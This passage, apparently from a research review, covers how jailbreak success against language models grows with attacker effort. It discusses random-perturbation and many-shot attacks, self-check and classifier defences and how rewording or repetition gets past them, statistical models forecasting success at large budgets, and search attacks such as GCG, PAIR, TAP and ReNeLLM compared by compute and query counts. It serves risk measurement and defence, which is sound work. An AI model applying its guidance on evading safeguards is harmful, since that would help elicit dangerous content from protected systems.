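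Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which changes worked on which requests. An attacker therefore probably has to search again for each new request, which a universal jailbreak would avoid. They also found that some requests are harder than others on nearly every model. When they ranked requests by the number of attempts needed, the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

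### Forecasting 10,000 attempts from fewer

The success rates followed a curve that Hughes and colleagues could fit with two numbers:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

This is a power law like the one for many-shot jailbreaking, except that a and b replace C and α, and it has no floor K.

Extrapolating from fewer attempts can be accurate, as the table's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 41% to 63%, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 to 0.47, or about 53% of its earlier value. If another tenfold increase in attempts reduces −log(ASR) by the same proportion, it falls to 0.25, which is a success rate of 78% and matches the rate measured at 10,000 attempts.

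Hughes and colleagues made such forecasts for all their models from the first 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts of success rates after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts tended to be too low for models that ended with high success rates, partly because the method assumed that any request that failed 1,000 times would never succeed. When the researchers gave those requests a small chance of success instead, the error for text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, but the forecast for images on that model became 32 points too high. Researchers can't tell from 1,000 failures whether a request has a one-in-5,000 chance of success per attempt or no chance, and the forecast depends on which it is.

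In the formula, −log(ASR) approaches zero as N grows, so the success rate approaches 100% even if some requests are unbreakable. The curve is therefore weak evidence for the suggestion by Hughes and colleagues that the attack "may eventually jailbreak any target request".

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested the power law over a longer range, with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts misjudged the share of requests still unbroken later on by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge, because the curve kept getting steeper on log-log axes. This is consistent with the 4.6-point error, since Biroli was forecasting over a hundredfold increase in attempts and Hughes's team over a tenfold one or less. Hughes's team had also noticed a slight downward bend for GPT-4o.

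Biroli's experiment also shows how much the number of requests that resist every attempt depends on the judge. A lenient judge counted at least one success for every request to the 3B model, but with stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests had none in 10,000 attempts. Some of those might still succeed with more attempts. In a blind human check of replies from the 3B model, only 14% of those flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter of the two judges.

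Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, instead of changing letters. This requires white-box access. He set the amount of noise so that a typical request would succeed on 1% to 5% of attempts, so the success rates in this experiment are little evidence of how safe the two models are.

### Adding many-shot examples

Repetition can be combined with a longer prompt. Hughes and colleagues put 100 examples of harmful answers in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in many-shot jailbreaking, and then made random changes to the whole text. The examples alone got harmful answers to 6.3% of requests. Random changes alone took 6,000 attempts per request to reach 74%. The combined attack reached 74% in 218 attempts, a 28-fold reduction. (The paper's introduction gives 274, which would be a 22-fold reduction.) With all 6,000 attempts, the combined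 attack reached 89%.

For GPT-4o and the Gemini models, the team instead added an opening text that another model had written and improved over several rounds. With this text, 149 attempts on GPT-4o and 71 on Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the results of 6,000 attempts without it.

An attack that needs fewer attempts may still use more tokens. If a plain attempt took 300 tokens including the reply, and each of the 100 examples took 100 tokens, then a combined attempt would take 10,300 tokens, or 34 times as many. The attack on Claude would then use more tokens in total despite its 28-fold saving in attempts. The count of attempts also excludes the work of preparing the examples, whose harmful answers came from earlier runs of the same attack on other requests.

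For a provider that caps attempts, the combined attack's higher success rate within the cap matters more than its price. A limit of 500 attempts per request would have held the plain attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a 57% success rate, while the combined attack passed 74% with fewer than 250. A limit on prompt length would have blocked the 100 examples but not the random changes.

### Identical attempts and varied ones against two defences

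In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on four open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests.

Random character changes succeeded for 89 of the 100 requests on Llama 3.1, 95 on Llama 3.3, 92 on Qwen and 62 on Gemma. Presenting the request as a piece of code for the model to complete, with the same prompt every time, succeeded for 92 to 97 requests on each model. The remaining three to eight requests failed in all 100 attempts.

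The results changed a great deal when the researchers added defences. One was SAGE, a self-check that instructs the model to assess the request before answering it in the same reply. The other was Llama Guard 3, a safeguard classifier that reads the prompt first. The table shows how many of the 100 requests Llama 3.1 8B answered at least once:

| What the attacker sends 100 times | No defence | Self-check | Classifier |
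| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plain request, identical | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| A new rewording each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| The code format, identical | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| The code format, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The classifier almost always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated exactly. Of the 100 prompts in the code format, 86 never got past it, 10 always did and 4 had mixed results. Repeating a blocked prompt therefore rarely helps, but each rewording gives the attacker another chance to get through.

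The self-check's verdict is part of the model's randomly sampled reply, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A single attempt in the code format got past the self-check 4.7% of the time, but 100 attempts at each request broke 67 requests. To test whether randomness explained this, Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's temperature from 1 to 0. The number of broken requests fell from 59 to 16 with the self-check, but only from 96 to 83 with no defence. (The 59 comes from a later run, after the team had corrected a mistake in the code format.) They recommend screening prompts in a separate step that always gives the same prompt the same verdict, but they did not measure how many harmless requests this would block.

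Success rates per attempt poorly predicted how many requests the attack broke. On Gemma, the self-check stopped 99.8% of attempts in the code format and the classifier stopped 95.6%, yet the attack broke 12 requests with the self-check and 10 with the classifier, a difference too small to rank the two defenses. The self-check let through about 23 successes spread over 12 requests, while the classifier let through about 440, nearly all of them repeats on the same few requests.

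Many of the successes were also of little use to an attacker. When the researchers counted only replies with specific, usable details, the number of requests broken fell from 67 to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B with the self-check, from 22 to 6 on Llama 3.3, from 22 to 8 on Qwen, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma.

The team also found a flaw in its earlier runs that could easily affect other studies. It had sent the same code-format prompt 100 times at temperature 0, so the "100 attempts" were practically one attempt copied 100 times. Every stored reply looked normal. Zhang and colleagues suggest reporting the share of distinct replies to each request, which would have exposed the problem.

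### Evidence on newer closed models

Biroli did not test leading closed models, citing the cost and the providers' terms of service, and Zhang's team also tested only open-weight models. But repetition still helped attackers against a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to prompt injection figures from February 2026.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested newer Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. One part of the study resembles Best-of-N jailbreaking because it disguises each request without learning from the replies. It sent each request once in each of six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. On Opus 4.8, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded (0.17%), and on Fable 5, 17 did (0.04%). Even if every success was on a different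 request, the six attempts succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

These rates are far below those of 2024, but six attempts are very weak evidence of what thousands would achieve. If every request to Opus 4.8 had the same 0.17% chance of success per attempt, and the attacker never ran out of equally good disguises, 1,000 attempts would break 82% of requests. If the 80 successes all came from a small group of easy requests and the rest had no chance, the share of requests broken would stay near 1% however many attempts the attacker made.

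## Statistical models that predict success at larger budgets

A thousand attempts might break most requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or only about 1%, depending mainly on how many requests have a chance of success per attempt (p) close to zero. Those requests remain unbroken after thousands of attempts, and the published models differ mainly in what they assume about them.

### Why the average falls as a power law

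If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. With p = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. But in the Best-of-N data, the average over 159 requests followed a power law, which falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the requests with the smallest p.

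If p is the chance that a single attempt breaks a given request, then after N attempts a request with p = 10/N has about a 0.005% (e⁻¹⁰) chance of remaining unbroken, while one with p = 0.1/N has a 90% chance. The unbroken requests are therefore mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below a small number x is c·x^b, then setting x = 1/N gives an unbroken share of about c·N^(−b), which is a power law.

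The exact calculation averages the failure probability over all requests. If the density of requests near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), then for large N

∫ (1 − p)^N · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law with exponent b only if the density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). (They state both results for −log(ASR), which nearly equals the unbroken share once most requests have broken.)

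With b = 1, the requests are spread evenly over small values of p, and a tenfold increase in attempts reduces the number of unbroken requests to 10% of what it was. With b = 0.2, many more requests have p close to zero, and the same increase reduces the number only to 63%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to the second case in the Best-of-N experiment.

In that experiment, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded at least once within the permitted attempts, so there was no large group of requests with a near-zero chance of success to slow the rise in the average success rate.

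They also used the result to estimate b, by fitting a distribution to the number of successes per request rather than a straight line to the measured success rates on log-log axes. If a request fails in all of 1,000 attempts, the fit treats its p as lying somewhere between zero and one in 1,000. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold, which would otherwise take 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling. Those data were generated to follow a power law, so the test doesn't show that real requests follow one. On real data, the two methods agreed closely for mathematics problems and less closely for jailbreaks.

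### SABER and the Beta distribution

SABER, a forecasting method developed by Feng and colleagues, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α takes the place of b and the unbroken share eventually falls in proportion to N^(−α).

A tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The forecast then starts from the success rate measured at n:

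ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

β has dropped out because it affects only a constant, which cancels when the unbroken share at N is divided by the share at n.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 attempts. If α = 0.4, the unbroken 60% shrinks by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3, by the time the attacker has made 10,000 attempts, and the forecast is about 90%. If α = 0.1, it shrinks by a factor of only 1.6, and the forecast is about 62%. Solving the formula for N gives the budget needed for a chosen success rate. To reach 90%, the attacker needs about 8,800 attempts in the first case and about 6 billion in the second. (A sentence in the paper gets this backwards and says that a small α means fast growth.)

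Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a maximum error of about 6. A simpler method, which takes each request's measured success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points on average because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times. Shah and colleagues used this simpler method to compare padding with repetition.

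The low average error is partly due to easy cases. In ten of the twelve combinations, the true rate at 1,000 attempts was about 88% or higher, which leaves little room to overestimate it. The test also extrapolated only tenfold. The fitted α describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of them has to refit it.

The ranking of attacks with different values of α can change as the budget grows. On GPT-4.1 mini, a trained model that writes attack suffixes had a higher success rate on the first attempt than random character changes did. The random changes overtook it at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model. A provider that tests its model with one attempt per attack could therefore prioritize defending against the attack that is less successful at larger budgets.

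### An exponential fall under strong attacks

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding attack text to a request can change the shape of the curve. They sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly with no attack text, with GCG suffixes, and with text from AutoDAN, another automated attack. The unbroken share fell roughly as a power law without attack text, but exponentially with a strong attack text.

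Their theorem covers both cases. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that a single reply is safe, and let e^(−μ) be the upper limit of s across requests. They assume that the share of requests whose s is within a small fraction ε of this limit is c·ε^ν. They call this the upper-edge assumption. For large N, it follows that

1 − ASR@N ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, then μ = 0 and the last factor equals 1, which leaves the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues. If even the safest requests have p = 0.001, then μ is about 0.001. The last factor is then 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000, so the curve looks like a power law at first and then falls much faster.

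On this account, a strong attack text changes the curve because it gives every request some minimum chance of success. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible replies form clusters and some clusters are unsafe. In the model, a strong attack shifts some probability into the unsafe clusters for every prompt, while a weak one leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe.

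The curve's shape also depends on the strength of the target model. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one.

### Barriers and a drifting exponent

Biroli rejects both the fixed exponent and the exponential regime. In his model, a harmful reply has to get over a barrier of height E, and the chance of doing so is p = e^(−E). Barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, which makes p log-normal. The unbroken share after N attempts is then the average of

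exp(−N·e^(−E))

over all requests.

A log-normal distribution has fewer requests at very small p than any power law. For Qwen2.5 7B, Biroli estimated a mean barrier of 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76. By those figures, about 7.7% of requests have p below one in 1,000, 0.31% have p below one in 10,000, and 0.003% have p below one in 100,000. The first tenfold step cuts the share by a factor of 25 and the next by more than 100, whereas a power law would cut it by the same factor each time. The curve therefore keeps getting steeper on log-log axes. For very large N, its local exponent is roughly

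(ln N − mean of E) / (variance of E)

In the data, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off.

Under this formula, if two models have the same mean barrier, the one whose barriers vary more is easier to attack at small budgets, because more requests have low barriers. But it is harder to attack at large budgets, because more requests have extremely high barriers.

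The full model has five parameters because it also covers attackers who resend each altered prompt several times. It splits the barrier into a part that depends on the request and a part that depends on the alteration. For the two Qwen models, the fitted values imply that resending a prompt at first helps about as much as altering it again, but helps less after roughly six to eight replies. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that 500 altered prompts did far better than 500 identical ones.

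Biroli fitted the model to data from 100 altered prompts per request and predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. With a lenient judge, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for a Beta fit. The model was also more accurate than the Beta fit under stricter judging, including when Biroli fitted each to half the requests and predicted the other half.

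These results support the log-normal shape but don't show that it allows forecasting from few replies. The fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 altered prompts, or 30,000 replies per request, to predict an experiment with 10,000. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally good until the unbroken share fell below one in 1,000. The experiment had only 400 requests, so below that share the comparison depends on the remaining failure probability of the hardest ones.

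Biroli attributes the exponential regime to small datasets. Once the number of attempts N is well above 1/p for the hardest request in the set, where p is its chance of success per attempt, attacks have succeeded on nearly all the other requests, and the average follows the hardest request's exponential curve. On the smaller Qwen model, this happened after about 100 attempts with the lenient judge but had not happened by 10,000 with a stricter one. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the exponential regime began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

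### What would tell the models apart

Small datasets could also produce the patterns that Halder and colleagues report. A strong attack text raises p for all requests, including the hardest one in the sample, so the collapse moves to a smaller N and becomes visible. A stronger target lowers p for all requests, which may move the collapse beyond the largest N in the experiment. Neither pattern shows that the minimum chance of success would hold in a much larger set of requests.

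Biroli altered prompts at random and hasn't tested attacks that search for an effective text, such as GCG, which he says his model doesn't describe. The decisive experiment would repeat his subset test with GCG suffixes. If the collapse stays at the same N as the number of requests grows from 100 to several thousand, the attack gives every request a minimum chance of success. If the collapse keeps moving to larger N, the small dataset is causing it.

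To separate the Beta distribution from the log-normal, researchers need a long range of N. The table shows four invented curves that agree at 100 and 1,000 attempts:

| Assumption about p | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta, α = 0.4 | 40% | 76% | 90% | 96% |
| Log-normal, median 0.3% | 40% | 76% | 96% | 99.7% |
| No request below one in 5,000 | 40% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
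| 15% of requests at exactly zero, the rest a power law | 40% | 76% | 83% | 85% |

At 10,000 attempts, the forecasts range from 83% to 98%. It could still be hard to separate the first two forecasts in a test with 100 requests, because the choice of requests alone can shift a measured rate of 90% by about six points. Using 400 requests reduces that margin to about three points but requires 4 million replies.

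### Zero and very small

The last row of the table has a ceiling of 85%. The Beta and log-normal models have no ceiling because they contain no requests with p exactly zero. Their prediction that every request will eventually break follows from the choice of distribution, not from the data.

No finite number of failures can show that a request will never succeed. A request with a 3% chance of success per attempt fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 100 failures are consistent with any success rate up to about 3%. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03%, but a request with that rate would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 10,000 attempts.

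A language model gives every possible text some probability, so p is never exactly zero if the software samples from the full distribution. It can be zero if the system discards the least probable tokens before sampling, as many do, or if a filter always blocks the prompt.

For a fixed budget, it hardly matters whether a request's probability of success per attempt, p, is zero or extremely small. In a Beta distribution with α = 0.05 and β = 1, about 40% of requests have a p below one in 100 million. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would reach practically the same maximum success rate if those requests were unbreakable. The difficult requests are those whose p is just too small for the test to detect but large enough for an attacker with a bigger budget to exploit.

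In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for unbreakable requests and got a fit that failed. They wanted to know what would happen beyond 100 attempts when an attacker sends requests in a code format to models with a self-check. Many requests had never succeeded, so they added a lump of requests with p = 0 to the Beta distribution of Feng and colleagues:

| Target | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted at 100 | Forecast for 1,000 |
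| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, Zhang and colleagues forecast a lower success rate at 1,000 attempts than they had already measured at 100. This is impossible because a request counts as broken after one successful attempt, so further attempts cannot lower the rate. They therefore drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

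They attribute the failure to the shape of the distribution, in which some requests succeed on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others rarely do. This can't explain the failure for Gemma, whose 22 successes were spread over 15 requests, so no request can have succeeded more than eight times in 100. The fitting method may be a better explanation. They chose the parameters to match summary statistics of the success rates, which doesn't ensure that the curve matches the share of requests broken at least once. The anchored SABER formula can't fail in this way because it starts from the measured share, but it would still need a reliable α.

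The measured share of broken requests can be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma experiment with a different random seed and on different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed (0.22% and 0.20%), but the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8. With so few successes, the number of different requests they fall on depends largely on luck. Even if none of 100 requests breaks, the true share that would break within the same budget could be as high as 3.6%.

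### Forecasts for a whole deployment

A provider also has to worry about millions of different prompts that users send once each. The danger here comes from the few prompts with the largest *p*, so the hardest requests matter little. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for predicting how the largest *p* grows with the number of prompts.

The method converts the p of each test prompt into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a straight line as that score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

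The line implies that −log p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, p is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A test that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

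Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The targets included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Some very large misses raised that average, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A baseline that assumed the scores followed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also guessed too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

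In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Forecasts of whether any prompt would have a p above 50% were right 75% of the time.

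They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when users send each prompt once. They used 1,000 test prompts to predict this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The total risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high probability of producing a harmful reply.

An attacker or tester could use the same forecasts to decide how to allocate a budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model for writing prompts with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. For a fixed amount of money, their forecasts correctly identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

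These forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. The simulated attackers didn't react to the model's replies. If one user finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the largest p can jump suddenly, and a line fitted to earlier prompts would not predict that.

### Measuring very small probabilities directly

Jones's method requires a value of p for each prompt. If p is one in 10,000, a decent estimate from plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sample replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If half the unsafe version's replies are harmful,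 and each of those is 10,000 times less likely under the original model, then p is 0.5/10,000, or 0.005%.

The test used 313 plain harmful requests and five small open-weight models. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary sampling also showed how much a single reply can miss:

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Within 10,000 attempts |
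| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column may be too high. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, with independent errors, would mark 63% of requests as broken at this budget even if every reply were safe.

Some of the estimated probabilities were far too small for ordinary sampling to find. For one request about demeaning people, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The most harmful rewording of this request had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. On Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate for the same request rose from zero to 14%. A near-zero estimate therefore applies only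 to one wording, and an attacker can try others.

The smallest estimates need caution, because 10,000 ordinary replies can't confirm a probability of 5 in a trillion. If the original model has a way of producing harm that the unsafe version rarely uses, a modest number of samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst p among new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with p at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

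1 − F(τ)^n

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, and the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues used, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

Importance sampling could also help to decide between the Beta and log-normal models, since it can estimate p for the hardest requests without waiting for an attack on them to succeed. However, it requires the language model's weights, so only the developer could use it on a closed model.

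## Experiments that give the attacker more search steps and computation

The statistical models of repeated attempts describe an attacker who learns nothing from failure. But in a guided search, the attacker generates several texts, scores them, keeps the best and edits those, so the fiftieth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first.

The formula for independent attempts therefore applies only if each attempt is a whole search. If one search breaks a given request with probability r, and the attacker starts afresh each time, M searches break it with probability 1 − (1 − r)^M. With r = 0.3, at least one of five searches succeeds 83% of the time.

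### What feedback is worth

Suppose exactly one string of 20 tokens would break a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An attacker who gets no feedback has about 10⁹⁰ strings to try. If the attacker learned after each try how many tokens were right, they could change one token at a time and would need at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 tries. No real model gives such precise feedback, but even a rough score can direct the search.

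GCG, the white-box attack from 2023, uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives GCG's original budget as 500 steps with 512 candidates each. That is 256,000 candidates for one 20-token suffix.

Random search does not use gradients. The attacker changes tokens at random and keeps a change if it improves the score. The attacker usually needs the model's next-token probabilities, which a provider can withhold. Genetic attacks keep a population of prompts, and mutate and recombine the best ones.

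PAIR needs only the target model's replies. A second language model, the attacker model, reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt. The 2023 paper that introduced PAIR is titled "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries". A later attack called TAP uses a tree search, trying several rewrites at each step and dropping the weak ones.

Feedback can also guide the choice between existing attacks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) make this choice with bandit algorithms, a standard method for dividing a limited number of trials among options with unknown rewards.

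### Counting an attack in FLOPs

Twenty queries and 256,000 candidates are hard to compare, so some researchers convert everything to FLOPs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation for the cost of running a language model once:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

For a model with 8 billion parameters, generating a 250-token reply takes about 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. A judge of the same size reading 2,000 tokens adds 32 TFLOPs. PAIR also uses computation to run the attacker model. In this study's version of GCG, each step tests 128 candidates of roughly 100 tokens and computes one set of gradients, which the researchers count as three more candidates. One step therefore takes about 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 FLOPs, or 210 TFLOPs, before the model writes any reply.

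Ehghaghi and colleagues then measured how much computation each attack needed, on average per request, to break half of the 200 HarmBench requests. They compared GCG and PAIR with an unguided attack that picks one of eight ready-made templates at random. The table shows their results in TFLOPs for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024:

| Target | Random templates | PAIR | GCG |
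| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. The templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten steps. An attacker who can choose between the methods would choose the templates, so the increase in computation for GCG gives the defender little protection.

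The absolute figures look too low. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, so by the study's formula a single verdict takes about 29 TFLOPs, more than the study's figure for the whole template attack on any of the three models. The ratios between attacks may also be wrong, since the judge accounts for a larger share of the total in attacks that use less computation.

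GCG also had only ten steps, or 1,280 candidates, which is one two-hundredth of its original budget. When the study lists the compute needed to reach 50% as infinite, it means the attack didn't reach 50% within ten steps. The FLOP count for the template attack leaves out the work people did to devise the templates. It therefore reflects only the compute needed to copy an attack that someone else has already found and published, which is almost none.

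Attackers can also do part of the computation on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and sent them to Qwen3 8B, a stand-in for a closed model. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%.

A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training was more resistant to PAIR than the ordinary version, but less resistant to GCG. PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest this is because the training used natural-language prompts, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble.

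### A plateau belongs to one attack

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on one FLOPs axis: optimisation, prompt revision by a model, sampling many candidates and picking the best, and genetic search. They fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's results. A curve of this type has the form

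success = S·(1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the computation spent, S is the plateau, and C₀ sets how soon the attack approaches it. When C equals C₀ the attack has reached 63% of its plateau, and at three times C₀ it has reached 95%.

A plateau at 60% doesn't mean that 40% of requests are safe. It means that this attack, as implemented, has stopped making progress. Take two invented attacks, one with S = 60% and C₀ = 10, the other with S = 95% and C₀ = 200:

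| Computation spent | First attack | Second attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 52% | 9% |
| 200 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 94% |

A tester who stopped at 20 would dismiss the second attack, and one who ran only the first would report a limit that doesn't exist. An attacker with a large budget can switch methods, restart, or use the result of one search as the starting point for another. The fitted form also assumes a plateau. A saturating exponential can fit a curve quite well even if the curve is still rising slowly at the largest budget in the data.

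Wang and colleagues found that prompt revision tended to use computation most efficiently, ahead of optimisation. To find out why, they compared single updates from the same starting state and found that the prompt-based attack made more progress. It also produced stealthier prompts.

Attacks typically succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a different pattern in the safety-trained Qwen3 4B, where safety training had made misinformation harder to elicit. The effort needed to reach a 50% success rate varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end. Which kind of harm is easiest to elicit therefore seems to depend on what a model's safety training covered. A benchmark-wide average can hide a category that takes a fifth as much effort as another.

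### The same number of calls to the target

Two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how often they call the target model. This matters for a hosted model because each call gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. Outsiders also don't know how many FLOPs a closed model uses. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave eleven attacks the same number of calls to the target and counted calls to the attacker model separately.

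On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random character changes. After 100 calls, random changes had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Averaged over five models, random changes succeeded on 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that search for better prompts with an attacker model or a similar method. But on GPT-4o, random changes reached 54.5%, below PAIR at 78.5% and TAP at 85.0%.

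ReNeLLM did far better than the other searching attacks. It succeeded on 98.7% of requests within 100 calls and used only 3.9 calls on average, partly because it checks its own rewrites before sending one. It may call the attacker model many times for each call to the target. A cap on queries would barely affect this attack, because most of the search takes place on the attacker's machines. PAIR made fewer calls to the attacker model but more to the target. No searching attack made the fewest calls to both models.

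These rates depend on a single automatic judge, Llama Guard 4, which made up to 100 judgments per request, any of which could be wrong. The target models date from 2024 and 2025.

Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the set-up, as a comparison with earlier results shows. PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B in the tests reported by He and colleagues, but *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports only 4%. Boreiko's team put a protective system prompt in front of the target and used a different attacker model, judge and stopping rule. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

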